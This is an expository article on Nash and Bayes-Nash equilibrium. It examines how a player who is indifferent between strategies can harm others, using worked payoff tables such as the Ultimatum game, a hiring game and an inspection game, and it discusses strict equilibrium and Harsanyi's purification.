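# Indifference in Nash and Bayes-Nash equilibrium: how a choice that costs a player nothing can harm the others

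## What Nash and Bayes-Nash equilibrium require of each player

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which what each person gets depends on what several people do. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices, one for each person, in which nobody could do better by changing only their own choice. John Nash defined it in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games* (1950), and economists now use it to predict how people bid, bargain, compete and vote. Bayes-Nash equilibrium extends the idea to situations in which some people know things that others do not.

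Both concepts rule out any choice that a player could improve on, but they allow any of the options that tie for best, even when the difference matters a great deal to someone else. For example, a departing tenant may find it equally easy to leave the boiler manual on the shelf or throw it away, while the next tenant would rather have it. Because the departing tenant has no reason to prefer either option, there can be one equilibrium in which the manual stays and another in which it is thrown away. How much harm such indifference can do, and whether a reasonable extra condition would prevent it, depend on the exact wording of the definitions.

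### Games, best responses and equilibrium

A game has a set of players, a set of strategies for each player, and a payoff function for each player. A strategy is a complete plan of action. The payoff function assigns a number to every combination of strategies, and a higher number means a result that the player likes better. The number covers everything the player cares about, so someone who is fond of a neighbour has payoffs that rise when the neighbour does better. When two strategies give a player the same payoff, kindness or spite therefore gives the player no further reason to choose one over the other. *Non-Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1951) also assumes that players act independently, without communicating or forming coalitions.

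Write s_i for the strategy of player i, s_-i for the strategies of all the other players, and u_i for player i's payoff. Following the definition in Apt and Simon (2022), in *A tutorial for computer scientists on finite extensive games with perfect information*, s_i is a best response to s_-i if

u_i(s_i, s_-i) ≥ u_i(t_i, s_-i) for every strategy t_i that player i could use instead.

A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies in which every player's strategy is a best response to the other players' strategies. This requires one inequality to hold for each alternative strategy open to each player, so with two players and two strategies each, there are only two inequalities.

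Each inequality uses "at least", which allows ties. Apt and Simon call a change of strategy a profitable deviation only if it strictly raises the payoff of the player who makes it, and an equilibrium is a combination of strategies from which no player has a profitable deviation. A combination can therefore be an equilibrium even if a player could switch strategies and receive the same payoff. Replacing "at least" with "more than" defines strict equilibrium, a much more demanding concept, and many games have no strict equilibrium.

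Player i's inequalities also contain only player i's payoffs. The other players' strategies appear in them because they affect those payoffs. An example from Nash's 1951 paper is an extreme case. Player 1 chooses a row and player 2 chooses a column, and each cell lists player 1's payoff first and player 2's second.

| | α | β |
|---|---|---|
| a | 1, 1 | 0, 1 |
| b | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |

Player 1 gets 1 if player 2 chooses α and 0 if player 2 chooses β, whichever row player 1 picks. Player 2's payoff likewise depends only on the row, so neither player's choice affects their own payoff. Each of the inequalities that equilibrium requires is therefore 1 ≥ 1 or 0 ≥ 0, and all four cells are equilibria, including the one where both players get 1 and the one where both get 0.

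The example works for a general reason. *Game Transformations That Preserve Nash Equilibria or Best Response Sets* (Tewolde, 2021) explains that a player's best responses stay the same if we multiply all of that player's payoffs by a positive number and add amounts that depend only on what the others do. The equilibria therefore stay the same too. The added amount cancels because it appears on both sides of each of the player's inequalities. We can construct Nash's table from a game in which every payoff is zero by adding 1 to player 1's payoff whenever player 2 chooses α and 1 to player 2's payoff whenever player 1 chooses a. Adding a million instead of 1 would leave the same equilibria. Two games can therefore have identical equilibria even if a choice that doesn't affect a player's own payoff is harmless to another player in one game and severely harmful in the other.

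Tewolde also proved the converse: among transformations that act on each player's payoffs separately and outcome by outcome, no others preserve the equilibria of every game. The equilibrium conditions depend only on each player's incentives, up to a choice of scale. They do not depend on the part of player i's payoff that player i cannot influence, which is the part determined by the other players' actions alone.

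### Mixed strategies and expected payoffs

Some games have no equilibrium if each player must settle on a single strategy. In Matching Pennies, two players each show heads or tails. Player 1 wins a point from player 2 if the coins match and loses one to player 2 if they differ. Whatever the coins show, the loser would have done better to show the other side.

Nash's solution was to let players randomise. A mixed strategy assigns a probability to each of a player's original, or pure, strategies. A player's payoff from a combination of mixed strategies is the expected payoff, which is the average of the payoffs from every combination of pure strategies, weighted by the probability that each combination comes up. Nash proved that every finite game has at least one equilibrium when players can use mixed strategies. In the equilibrium of Matching Pennies, each player shows heads with probability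 one half and expects a payoff of zero, and neither can do better against an opponent who does the same.

The expected payoff from a mixed strategy is a weighted average of the payoffs from the pure strategies in it. An average cannot exceed its largest component, so checking an equilibrium only requires comparing each player's payoff with what the pure alternatives would give. Nash noted that a player in equilibrium gives positive probability only to pure strategies that are best responses, because dropping an inferior one would raise the average. A player who mixes two pure strategies in equilibrium is therefore indifferent between them.

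### Private information

Players in real life often do not know one another's payoffs. In *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III* (1967), the economist John Harsanyi discussed two firms that compete on price without knowing each other's costs. The price a firm should charge depends on what it believes about its rival's costs, what it believes the rival believes about the firm's own costs, and so on without end. Harsanyi found a way to avoid writing out this infinite series of beliefs.

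In Harsanyi's model, called a Bayesian game, each player has a type, which represents everything the player knows privately, such as their costs, tastes, resources and information about the others. Before play begins, chance draws the types from a probability distribution, called the prior, that all the players know. Each player learns their own type, uses it and the prior to work out how likely the others' types are, and then acts. A strategy is a function that assigns an action to every type the player could have. It includes types the player doesn't actually have because the other players have to consider those too.

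Write θ_i for player i's type and θ for the whole list of types. A combination of strategies is a Bayes-Nash equilibrium if, for every player i, every type θ_i and every alternative action a_i,

E[u_i(s_i(θ_i), s_-i(θ_-i); θ) | θ_i] ≥ E[u_i(a_i, s_-i(θ_-i); θ) | θ_i].

The symbol E[… | θ_i] stands for the expected value given what player i knows as type θ_i. Unlike the earlier inequality, this one uses expected payoffs, and each type has its own list. As before, the sign is "at least", and the other players' payoffs do not appear. Harsanyi showed in the sequel, *Games with Incomplete Information Played by “Bayesian” Players Part II*, that the Nash equilibria of the constructed game correspond exactly to the Bayesian equilibria of the original situation.

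The MIT OpenCourseWare notes *Static Games with Incomplete Information* give an example in which a firm decides whether to hire a worker. The worker knows their own ability, but the firm knows only that it is high with probability 3/4 and low with probability 1/4. The firm's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | High ability | Low ability |
|---|---|---|
| Firm hires, worker works | 1, 2 | 1, 1 |
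| Firm hires, worker shirks | 0, 1 | −1, 2 |
| Firm does not hire | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

In one equilibrium the firm hires, the high-ability type works and the low-ability type shirks. The firm expects 3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × (−1) = 1/2, more than the zero it would get by not hiring, and each type of worker gets 2 instead of the 1 it would get by switching. In another equilibrium the firm does not hire, and both types plan to shirk. Hiring would now bring the firm 3/4 × 0 + 1/4 × (−1) = −1/4, so it does better by not hiring. The worker is indifferent between plans because each gives zero, and the worker's inequalities hold as 0 ≥ 0. But if the high-ability type planned to work, the firm would want to hire, and both sides would be better off.

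Some texts apply the inequalities to the payoff that a player expects before learning their type. Brown University's *Bayesian Games* (2025), another set of course notes, presents this version as equivalent to the type-by-type one, which is correct as long as every type has positive probability. If the prior gives a type probability zero, then, as MIT OpenCourseWare points out, that type's action has no effect on the player's overall expectation, so plain Nash equilibrium does not restrict it, although the type-by-type version of Bayes-Nash equilibrium does. Leaving the action unrestricted does not harm the other players in expectation, because a type with probability zero does not affect their expected payoffs.

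### Weakly optimal and weakly dominated

A best response maximizes a player's payoff against the strategies the others are actually playing, whereas dominance compares two strategies against everything the others might play. A strategy s_i strictly dominates t_i if it gives player i a higher payoff than t_i against every possible combination of the others' strategies, s_-i. It weakly dominates t_i if it never gives a lower payoff and gives a higher one against at least one s_-i.

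No equilibrium can contain a strictly dominated strategy, since the player would gain by switching to the one that dominates it. A weakly dominated strategy can survive, because the cases in which it does worse may be cases that do not arise. Nash's 1951 paper has an example of this as well:

| | α | β |
|---|---|---|
| a | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| b | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

The pair (b, β) is an equilibrium. Against β, player 1 gets zero from either row, so b is weakly optimal, meaning tied for best against what player 2 does. But row a is never worse than b and is better against α, so b is weakly dominated. Nash listed (b, β) as an example of instability. The high-ability worker who plans to shirk is in the same position, because working is better if the firm hires and no worse if it does not.

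Weak optimality and weak dominance are easy to confuse, but whether b is weakly optimal depends only on the column player 2 has chosen, while whether it is weakly dominated depends on all the columns. If player 2 chooses α here, b is still weakly dominated but no longer optimal. In the earlier table, where each player's choice affects only the other's payoff, rows a and b give player 1 the same payoff in every column, so b is weakly optimal against both columns and is not weakly dominated. Yet moving from a to b lowers player 2's payoff by one point. A rule against weakly dominated strategies would therefore eliminate the equilibrium (b, β) in this table but none of the equilibria in the earlier one.

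### Harm, Pareto comparison and the sum of payoffs

To call an equilibrium bad for the other players, we need a measure of how they fare. The measure that assumes the least says that a change of strategy harms player j if it lowers player j's payoff, which requires no comparison between players. In a Bayesian game, this payoff is an expected payoff, and whether a change harms player j can depend on whether we take the expectation before or after player j learns their type. A change can hurt one type of player j and help another by an offsetting amount, leaving player j's expected payoff before learning their type unchanged.

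One outcome is Pareto-worse than another if at least one player is worse off in it and nobody is better off. In the last table, (b, β) is Pareto-worse than (a, α), although both are equilibria. The weak Pareto principle is more cautious and ranks one outcome above another only when everyone strictly prefers it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* describes it as one of the least contentious conditions in its field. It cannot rank the outcomes of a tie, because the player who makes the choice is indifferent between them. The first definition allows for indifference, but it also gives no ranking when a change that leaves the chooser indifferent hurts one bystander and benefits another.

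Adding up the payoffs gives a ranking in such cases, but it assumes that a unit of payoff means the same for everyone. Suppose a player is indifferent between two strategies, and switching from one to the other lowers player 2's payoff by 3 and raises player 3's by 2, so the sum falls by 1. If we double all of player 3's payoffs, which only changes the unit they are measured in, the same switch raises the sum by 1. Player 2 still loses and player 3 still gains, and the equilibria are the same, since Tewolde's result allows a different scale for each player.

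Equilibrium theory does not require different players' payoffs to be measured on a common scale. Harsanyi observed that, under most solution concepts, multiplying different players' payoffs by different positive constants leaves a game's solution unchanged. Nash, writing about games with coalitions, thought it "unnecessarily restrictive" to assume that payoffs are comparable between players. Adding payoffs across players therefore requires an assumption from outside the theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that gains and losses must be comparable between people, and that knowing how strongly each person prefers one thing to another on their own scale is not enough. Where payoffs are sums of money, as in many models of auctions and contracts, the total is an amount of money, but treating it as total welfare still assumes that a dollar is worth as much to one player as to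 the next.

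## Costless harm: its definition, and the games in which it cannot occur

One player's indifference can hurt another even in a game with a single decision. Karagözoğlu, Keskin and Sağlam (2013), in *A minimally altruistic refinement of Nash equilibrium*, give an example in which player 1 chooses a row and player 2 has only one strategy:

| | Player 2's only strategy |
|---|---|
| x | 2, 1 |
| y | 2, 0 |

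Player 1 gets 2 from either row, so the only equilibrium condition is 2 ≥ 2, and both rows are equilibria. If we replace the 1 with 1,000, row y is still an equilibrium, even though player 1 could switch to x without loss and give player 2 a payoff of 1,000. The equilibrium conditions therefore don't limit how much a player can lose through someone else's indifference.

### The definition and two different problems

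Suppose that s is a Nash equilibrium and that player i could switch from s_i to another strategy, t_i. The switch is a costless harmful deviation if

u_i(t_i, s_-i) = u_i(s_i, s_-i), and

u_j(t_i, s_-i) < u_j(s_i, s_-i) for at least one other player j.

An equilibrium is exposed if some player has a costless harmful deviation from it. In a game with private information, a type of player i can do costless harm if another action gives that type the same expected payoff and lowers the payoff that player j expects.

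In the example, x is exposed because player 1 can move to y, which lowers player 2's payoff by one point and leaves player 1's unchanged. Row y is not exposed, since player 1's only alternative would help player 2, but in y player 1 has already broken the tie in the way that harms player 2. Fixing one of these problems can make the other worse. If we discarded every exposed equilibrium, we would reject x and keep y, which is worse for player 2 and no better for player 1. If we instead required players to break ties in one another's favour, we would keep x, but player 2 would still depend on player 1 to follow a rule that player 1 gains nothing by following.

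A costless harmful deviation does not always lead to another equilibrium, because the other players may want to respond to it. In the Ultimatum game, which Apt and Simon use as an example, player 1 demands a whole-number percentage of some good. Player 2 either accepts and gets the rest, or rejects, in which case both get nothing. In one equilibrium, player 1 demands 100 and player 2 accepts every demand. Player 2 gets zero whether they accept or reject a demand of 100, but rejecting it would reduce player 1's payoff from 100 to 0. If player 2 planned to reject only 100, however, player 1 would do better to demand 99. That gives a second equilibrium, with payoffs of 99 and 1, which is not exposed because player 2 would lose a point by rejecting 99.

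The definition keeps the other players' strategies fixed, so it leaves out harm that occurs through their responses. In one equilibrium of the hiring example, the firm does not hire because the worker plans to shirk. With the firm's strategy fixed at not hiring, the worker's plan does not lower the firm's payoff, so the equilibrium is not exposed.

### When every choice harms someone

With three or more players, a tie can put two bystanders in conflict. *Existence of Secure Equilibrium in Multi-Player Games with Perfect Information* (De Pril, Flesch and colleagues, 2014) describes a game in which only player 1 has a choice. One action gives the three players (1, 2, 0) and the other gives them (1, 0, 2). Both actions are equilibria, and both are exposed to costless harm, because switching takes 2 from one bystander and gives it to the other. The paper uses this game to show that even a very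 simple game may have no equilibrium without a costless harmful deviation. Comparing total payoffs does not help to choose between the actions, since both give a total of 3.

A traffic example from Karagözoğlu and colleagues is similar. Three drivers each choose between two routes, and a driver arrives on time only if nobody else takes the same route. Arriving on time is worth 1 and arriving late is worth 0. Of the eight combinations, the six in which the drivers split two and one are equilibria. In each of them, either of the two late drivers could switch routes and still be late, but the switch would make the driver who had been alone late and let the one left behind arrive on time. All six equilibria are therefore exposed.

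### Harm for gain and costly spite

Players also harm one another because it pays, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma:

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Defect | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player who defects from mutual cooperation gains 1 and lowers the other player's payoff by 2. The only equilibrium is for both to defect, and it is strict, because a player who switched to cooperating would drop from 1 to 0. Neither player is ever indifferent, so a tie-breaking rule would change nothing. To make mutual cooperation an equilibrium, we would have to reduce the gain from defecting by at least 1. In the game with payoffs (2, 1) and (2, 0), by contrast, any reward for choosing x, however small, would make x the only equilibrium.

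In the opposite case, costly spite, a player gives something up to hurt someone. If player 1 demands 99 in the Ultimatum game and player 2 rejects, player 2 gives up 1 to take 99 away from player 1. The equilibrium conditions exclude this, since player 2 would have done better by accepting. For a person who would enjoy refusing, the payoffs are different and the refusal is harm for gain. Costless harm lies between the two, and the equilibrium conditions neither require nor exclude it.

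### Transference of decision-maker indifference

In some games a player who is indifferent cannot affect anyone else. Marx and Swinkels (1997), in *Order independence for iterated weak dominance*, studied a condition called transference of decision-maker indifference, or TDI, while investigating when the order in which one eliminates weakly dominated strategies matters. A game satisfies TDI if, for every player i, every two strategies r_i and t_i of that player, and every combination s_-i of the others' strategies,

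u_i(r_i, s_-i) = u_i(t_i, s_-i) implies u_j(r_i, s_-i) = u_j(t_i, s_-i) for every player j.

TDI means that whenever the player who is choosing is indifferent between two strategies, everyone else is indifferent too. When it holds, no equilibrium in pure strategies is exposed, and no player in such an equilibrium can have harmed another by the way they broke a tie.

TDI applies only when the player who chooses is indifferent. *Iterated weak dominance and subgame dominance* (Østerdal, 2003) compares it with a stricter condition that Gretlein studied in 1983, under which two outcomes that tie for any player must tie for all of them. Suppose that player 2 chooses between payoffs of (0, 1) and (0, 2) while player 1 has no choice. Gretlein's condition fails because player 1 is indifferent between the outcomes and player 2 is not. TDI still holds because player 2, who makes the choice, strictly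 prefers the second outcome.

TDI is also stronger than we need to rule out costless harm in equilibrium, because it covers every combination of strategies, including those that occur in no equilibrium. *Uniform Proofs of Order Independence for Various Strategy Elimination Procedures* (Apt, 2018) describes a version for a single pair of strategies. Two strategies are compatible if, whenever the player choosing between them gets the same payoff from both, every other player does too. We can use this definition to find which pairs of strategies make a game fail TDI. In the Ultimatum game, "accept everything" and "accept everything except a demand of 100" are not compatible, because against a demand of 100, player 2 gets 0 from both, while player 1 gets 100 from the first and 0 from the second. "Accept everything" and "accept everything except a demand of 99" are compatible, because they lead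 to different results only when player 1 demands 99, and player 2 then prefers to accept.

Several familiar kinds of game satisfy TDI. In a two-player zero-sum game, such as Matching Pennies, the payoffs always add up to zero, so if one player's payoff stays the same, the other's must too. This argument doesn't extend to three players. If we subtract 1 from every payoff in the example from De Pril and colleagues, we get (0, 1, −1) and (0, −1, 1). This three-player game is zero-sum, but player 1 can still do costless harm.

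Strictly competitive games are a larger class of two-player games, in which one player prefers an outcome exactly when the other prefers the alternative. Apt and Simon point out that these games satisfy TDI too, since a tie for one player has to be a tie for the other. The definition compares outcomes only by rank, however, so the protection does not extend to expected payoffs. Consider this game:

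| | α | β |
|---|---|---|
| a | 1, −1 | 1, −1 |
| b | 0, 0 | 2, −10 |

The players rank the outcomes in opposite orders, so the game is strictly competitive. In one equilibrium, player 1 chooses a and player 2 picks each column with probability one half. Player 1 expects a payoff of 1 from a and the same from b, the average of 0 and 2. But if player 1 switches to b, player 2's expected payoff falls from −1 to −5. In a two-player zero-sum game, the players' expected payoffs always add up to zero, so a switch that leaves player 1's unchanged also leaves player 2's unchanged.

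Common-interest games, in which all players' payoffs are equal in every outcome, satisfy TDI because a change that leaves one player's payoff the same leaves everyone's the same. They can still have bad equilibria, such as (b, β) in Nash's game with payoffs of (1, 1) for the pair (a, α) and (0, 0) everywhere else. No single player's indifference causes that result, because neither player can change the payoffs alone.

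The remaining class consists of games in which players move one at a time and see all earlier moves, with no chance moves. Apt and Simon call such a game "without relevant ties" if, at every point where a player moves, no two endings still within reach give that player the same payoff. Games without relevant ties satisfy TDI, which we can show by comparing two strategies of player i while the others' strategies stay fixed. If both strategies lead to the same ending, everyone's payoff is the same. If they lead to different endings, the two courses of play must separate at a point where player i moves, because the others' strategies are fixed. Both endings are within reach from that point, so they give player i different payoffs, and player i is not indifferent between the two strategies.

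The argument also explains why TDI is more useful here than a ban on ties. Two strategies that differ only at positions the players never reach always give their owner the same payoff. Almost any game with several moves therefore has ties between strategies, but these are harmless because both strategies lead to the same ending. Chess also has many relevant ties, since a great many different endings count as a win, a draw or a loss. It still satisfies TDI because it is a two-player zero-sum game. McFarland-Marx and Swinkels (1993), in *Order Independence for Iterated Weak Dominance*, similarly noted that their condition covers some important games that cannot be written as sequential games free of coincidental ties.

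When TDI holds in a sequential game of this kind, the way players break ties does not affect the payoffs in a subgame perfect equilibrium. Such an equilibrium is a combination of strategies that is a Nash equilibrium from every position onwards, including positions that play does not reach. In a finite game, we can find all subgame perfect equilibria by working backwards from the end and picking a best move for the player at each position. Where a player has several best moves, we can pick any of them, and different picks may produce different equilibria. Apt and Simon prove that under TDI all of these equilibria give the same payoffs, because moves that tie for the mover also tie for everyone else, so the pick does not change the position's value to any player. *Iterated Elimination of Weakly Dominated Strategies in Well-Founded Games* (2023) extends the result to games in which every play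 ends but players may have infinitely many moves, as long as there are only finitely many outcomes. Without TDI, the payoffs can differ. The Ultimatum game has two subgame perfect equilibria, with payoffs (100, 0) and (99, 1), which differ in how player 2 responds to an offer of nothing.

### Are ties rare accidents?

One could argue that a theory can ignore exact ties because they have probability zero when payoffs are random. Suppose we fill in the table of a finite game by drawing each payoff independently from a continuous distribution, such as the uniform distribution between 0 and 1. The probability that any two given payoffs are equal is zero, and the table has only finitely many pairs, so the probability that it contains any tie is also zero. Without ties, every equilibrium in pure strategies is strict, and nobody in it can do costless harm. This argument does not cover mixed equilibria,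 in which the players' own probabilities create ties. Karagözoğlu and colleagues observe that their refinement, in which players break ties in favour of others, excludes nothing in a game without ties.

The assumption that the payoffs are independent is much harder to defend. In *On "Indifference" and Backward Induction in Games with Perfect Information*, Megiddo (2023) points out that an outcome includes a consequence for each player, and that people can have strict preferences about what happens to themselves while being indifferent to what happens to others. Suppose that each of two people either receives a parcel or does not. A person who cares only about their own parcel has two payoff levels for the four outcomes, so some outcomes tie. If we drew four unrelated numbers for that person's payoffs, we would be assuming that they care, at least slightly, whether the other parcel arrives.

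The rules of many institutions create ties in this way. Take a flat-fee contract under which a caretaker earns 100 and can use either of two equally tiring methods, one worth 500 to the employer and the other worth 200. After wages, the payoffs to the caretaker and the employer are (100, 400) and (100, 100). If the wage rises to 101, they become (101, 399) and (101, 99), and the caretaker is still indifferent. If we drew the wage and the value of each method at random, the caretaker would always be indifferent, because the contract pays the same amount for either method.

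Something similar can happen in a second-price auction, where the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Suppose two bidders value an object at 10 and 6 and bid those amounts, so the winner pays 6 and gains 4. The loser could have bid 9 and still lost and paid nothing, but the winner would have gained only 1. Raising the bid to 9 is therefore a costless harmful deviation, as long as the loser is sure that 9 will lose. Other valuations would leave the same kind of tie, because every losing bid gives its bidder zero. If we count the seller as a player, the seller gains the 3 that the winner loses, much as one bystander gains what the other loses in the example with payoffs (1, 2, 0) and (1, 0, 2).

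In voting, indifference can be harmless or harmful. If a candidate is ahead by three votes or more, no single voter can change the winner by switching to the runner-up. Anyone who cares only about who wins is then indifferent to how any one person votes. Indifference can do harm when a voter who likes two candidates equally can decide which of them wins, and other people care a great deal about the result. Some models of voting exclude this case by assuming that no voter is indifferent between candidates. That assumption is hard to maintain when candidates choose their policies, because two of them may choose positions equally far from a voter's ideal, on opposite sides.

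Megiddo argues that ties cannot be dismissed by changing the payoffs very slightly to remove them, because the other players have to anticipate which way the tie will go, and their reactions can have large effects. In one of his games, player 1 moves first and gives player 2 a payoff of either 1 or 0. Player 2 then decides whether player 1 gets 1 or 0, which does not affect player 2's own payoff.

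Suppose we break player 2's ties by adding 0.001 to player 2's payoff from one of the two options at each decision. If we add it to rewarding generosity and to refusing to reward meanness, player 1 will be generous and each player will get about 1. If we add it to the opposite options, player 1 will be mean and player 2 will get almost nothing. Player 2's payoff therefore differs by about 1 between two equally small adjustments, and the original payoffs give no reason to prefer either one.

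The other players can still be harmed even if everyone always has a slight preference. Suppose the payoffs are (2, 1,000) for x and (2.001, 0) for y, so player 1 slightly prefers y. There is no tie, the game satisfies TDI, and y is the only equilibrium. Compared with x, player 1 gains 0.001 and player 2 loses 1,000.

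## Strict equilibrium, and why mixed strategies cannot satisfy it

Since costless harm requires a tie, we could try to prevent it by accepting only strict equilibria, in which, for every player i,

u_i(s_i, s_-i) > u_i(t_i, s_-i) for every strategy t_i other than s_i.

Player i can deviate and harm the others without lowering their own payoff only if some other strategy t_i gives i the same payoff as s_i. By definition, a strict equilibrium has no such t_i, so this kind of harm can't occur there. Strictness doesn't prevent harm that benefits the player causing it, however. Mutual defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma is strict, even though each player's defection lowers the other's payoff.

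In some games strictness removes only the equilibria we would want to remove. *Alternative Concepts*, a chapter of lecture notes on strategic games, uses the Battle of the Sexes, in which two people want to go out together but prefer different events:

| | F | B |
|---|---|---|
| F | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| B | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

Both (F, F) and (B, B) are strict equilibria. There is also a mixed equilibrium in which each player picks their own favourite event with probability 2/3 and has an expected payoff of 2/3. In that equilibrium, player 1 could choose F every time and still expect 2/3, but player 2's expected payoff would fall to 1/3. Requiring strictness rules out the mixed equilibrium and keeps the other two, in which neither player can harm the other without lowering their own payoff.

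But strictness doesn't depend on the other players' payoffs, so it also rules out ties that harm nobody. The Ultimatum game's equilibrium with payoffs of 99 and 1 is not exposed, but it is not strict either, because player 2 would get the same payoff by planning to reject a demand of 50, which player 1 never makes. The game has no strict equilibrium, since player 1 makes only one demand and player 2 loses nothing by changing the planned response to any other demand.

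### Why every strategy in a mixture must tie

Mixed equilibria are never strict, because a player in equilibrium mixes only pure strategies that tie for best. Suppose the best pure strategy gives player i a payoff of v, and player i puts probability p on one that is worse by d. Player i then expects at most v − pd and could gain at least pd by switching to the best strategy, so the mixture cannot be part of an equilibrium. With p = 0.2 and d = 3, the gain is at least 0.6.

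Player i can therefore switch to any one of those pure strategies, or mix them in any other proportions, and still get v. In a strict equilibrium, any switch would lower the player's payoff, so every strict equilibrium is in pure strategies. Matching Pennies has no equilibrium in pure strategies, so it has no strict equilibrium. *Alternative Concepts* concludes that Nash's existence theorem has no counterpart for strict equilibrium, which makes the concept less useful.

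The mixed equilibrium of Matching Pennies is also harmless, because the game is zero-sum and has only two players. Requiring strictness would rule out the game's only equilibrium without protecting anyone.

### Why the existence proof needs weak inequalities

Nash's first existence proof uses Shizuo Kakutani's fixed-point theorem. For each combination σ of mixed strategies, we form the set of all combinations in which every player uses a best response to σ. An equilibrium is a combination that belongs to its own set. Kakutani's theorem guarantees that one exists if every set has at least one member and contains every weighted average of any two members, and if the best responses have a closed graph.

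A closed graph means that if each τ_k is a best response to σ_k, and the sequences σ_k and τ_k converge to σ and τ, then τ is a best response to σ. Ordinary best responses have this property because expected payoffs change continuously with the probabilities, so a payoff that is at least as high as another at every step is also at least as high in the limit. A strict inequality, however, can become an equality in the limit. For example, 1/k is greater than zero for every k, but its limit is zero.

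Matching Pennies shows how this breaks the proof. If player 2 shows heads with probability q, player 1 expects 2q − 1 from heads and 1 − 2q from tails. Heads is the only best response when q is above 1/2, and tails is when q is below 1/2. At exactly 1/2, heads, tails and every mixture of them give the same expected payoff. If a best response had to beat every alternative, heads would qualify at q = 0.6, 0.51 and 0.501, but player 1 would have no best response at the limit of 0.5, where the game has its only equilibrium.

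Ties can also appear in the limit when the payoffs change. Suppose that player 1 chooses between x and y, player 2 has no choice, and the payoffs depend on a whole number k:

| | Player 1 | Player 2 |
|---|---|---|
| x | 2 + 1/k | 1,000 |
| y | 2 | 0 |

Player 1 prefers x by 0.1 when k is 10 and by 0.001 when k is 1,000. Row x is a strict equilibrium for every k, however large. In the limit, both rows give player 1 exactly 2, so x is still an equilibrium but no longer a strict one. Player 1 can then move to y, which lowers player 2's payoff by 1,000 and leaves player 1's unchanged.

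If we accepted only strict equilibria, we would predict x when player 1 prefers it by a billionth and predict nothing when the difference is zero, although we could never measure payoffs that precisely. A rule against exposed equilibria would also reject x when the difference is zero, but x is still a Nash equilibrium there. Nash observed that the equilibria of any one game form a closed set, because equations between continuous functions describe them. The same reasoning applies when the payoffs change, so a limit of equilibria of nearby games is an equilibrium of the limiting game.

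### An inspection game

Mixed equilibria can be much more harmful than the one in Matching Pennies. Suppose a firm decides whether to comply with a safety rule, and an inspector decides at the same time whether to inspect. The firm gets 0 if it complies. If it violates the rule, it gains 5 if the inspector stays away and loses 5 if the inspector comes. The inspector loses 1 by inspecting and 10 from an unseen violation. The firm's payoff comes first.

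| | Inspect | Do not inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Comply | 0, −1 | 0, 0 |
| Violate | −5, −1 | 5, −10 |

No cell is an equilibrium. If the firm complies, the inspector prefers to stay away, but then the firm prefers to violate. If the firm violates, the inspector prefers to inspect, but then the firm prefers to comply.

Let r be the probability that the inspector inspects. The firm expects 5(1 − r) − 5r = 5 − 10r from violating and 0 from complying. If these differ, the firm will choose the better option for certain, which we have just seen cannot happen in equilibrium. So r must be 1/2. Now let v be the probability that the firm violates. The inspector gets −1 from inspecting and expects −10v from staying away. Since the inspector randomizes, these must be equal, so v is 1/10. In the game's only equilibrium, the inspector inspects half the time and the firm violates one time in ten. The firm's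 expected payoff is 0 and the inspector's is −1.

Suppose the firm violates every time, while the inspector continues to inspect half the time. The firm still expects 0, because it gains 5 as often as it loses 5. The inspector's expected payoff falls by 4.5, from −1 to ½ × (−1) + ½ × (−10) = −5.5. If the firm had instead complied every time, it would also have expected 0, and the inspector's payoff would have risen to −0.5.

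The inspector can also harm the firm without lowering its own payoff. If the firm violates one time in ten, inspecting every time still gives the inspector −1, but it lowers the firm's expected payoff from 0 to −0.5.

The possible harm to the inspector has no upper limit. If the inspector's payoff from an unseen violation is −1,000 instead of −10, the equilibrium probability of a violation falls to 1/1,000. The inspector still inspects half the time, because that probability depends only on the firm's payoffs, and the inspector's expected payoff is still −1. But if the firm violated every time, the inspector's expected payoff would fall to −500.5, while the firm's would still be 0.

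These ties arise only when the other player mixes. If the inspector's action is certain, the firm gets different payoffs from complying and violating, and if the firm's action is certain, the inspector's two choices also give the inspector different payoffs. Transference of decision-maker indifference therefore holds for pure strategies, but it gives no protection when mixing creates a tie.

A small change in the payoffs would not remove the tie either. If the firm loses 15 instead of 5 when the inspector catches it, it expects 5 − 20r from violating, so the equilibrium probability of inspection falls from 1/2 to 1/4 and the firm is indifferent again. The heavier penalty makes the possible harm worse because inspections are now rarer, and a firm that always violates reduces the inspector's expected payoff to −7.75.

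### Why would anyone mix in the required proportions?

The heavier penalty also leaves the firm's probability of violating at 1/10, because that probability has to make the inspector indifferent and so depends only on the inspector's payoffs. But the firm has no reason to keep the inspector indifferent, because it would do equally well by violating half the time, or always. People also do not usually seem to make such decisions by tossing a weighted coin.

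One answer is that the probability describes a population. If nine firms in ten always comply and one always violates, an inspector who meets a firm at random faces a violation probability of 1/10, although no firm randomises. This does not explain why exactly one firm in ten violates when every firm is indifferent.

Harsanyi (1973) gave a more complete answer in *Games with randomly disturbed payoffs*. Payoffs in a model are approximate, and a real player may have small private reasons to prefer one action. If we add these reasons to the model, almost every player has a single best action and no longer needs to randomise. The other players cannot see these reasons, so the player's behaviour looks random to them. Game theorists call this purification, because pure strategies replace the mixed ones.

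We can try this in the inspection game. Suppose the firm's payoff from violating changes by εx, where ε is a small fixed number and x is equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1. Only the firm knows x. The inspector's payoff from inspecting changes by εy, where y has the same distribution as x and is independent of it. Only the inspector knows y.

The firm violates if 5 − 10r + εx is greater than zero, which happens when x is above (10r − 5)/ε. The inspector inspects if −1 + εy is greater than −10v, which happens when y is above (1 − 10v)/ε. The chance that x or y exceeds a threshold h between −1 and 1 is (1 − h)/2. Putting the two thresholds into this formula and rearranging gives

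r = 1/2 + ε(1 − 2v)/10 and v = 1/10 + ε(2r − 1)/10.

| Size of the private reasons, ε | Probability of violation | Probability of inspection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.54% | 57.69% |
| 0.1 | 10.02% | 50.80% |
| 0.01 | 10.00% | 50.08% |

As ε shrinks, the probabilities approach 1/10 and 1/2, as in the original equilibrium. The firm now violates when its own x is high enough to make that worthwhile, rather than having to keep to a proportion that gives it no benefit. If violations were more common than in the table, the inspector would have reason to inspect more often, and fewer firms would then want to violate.

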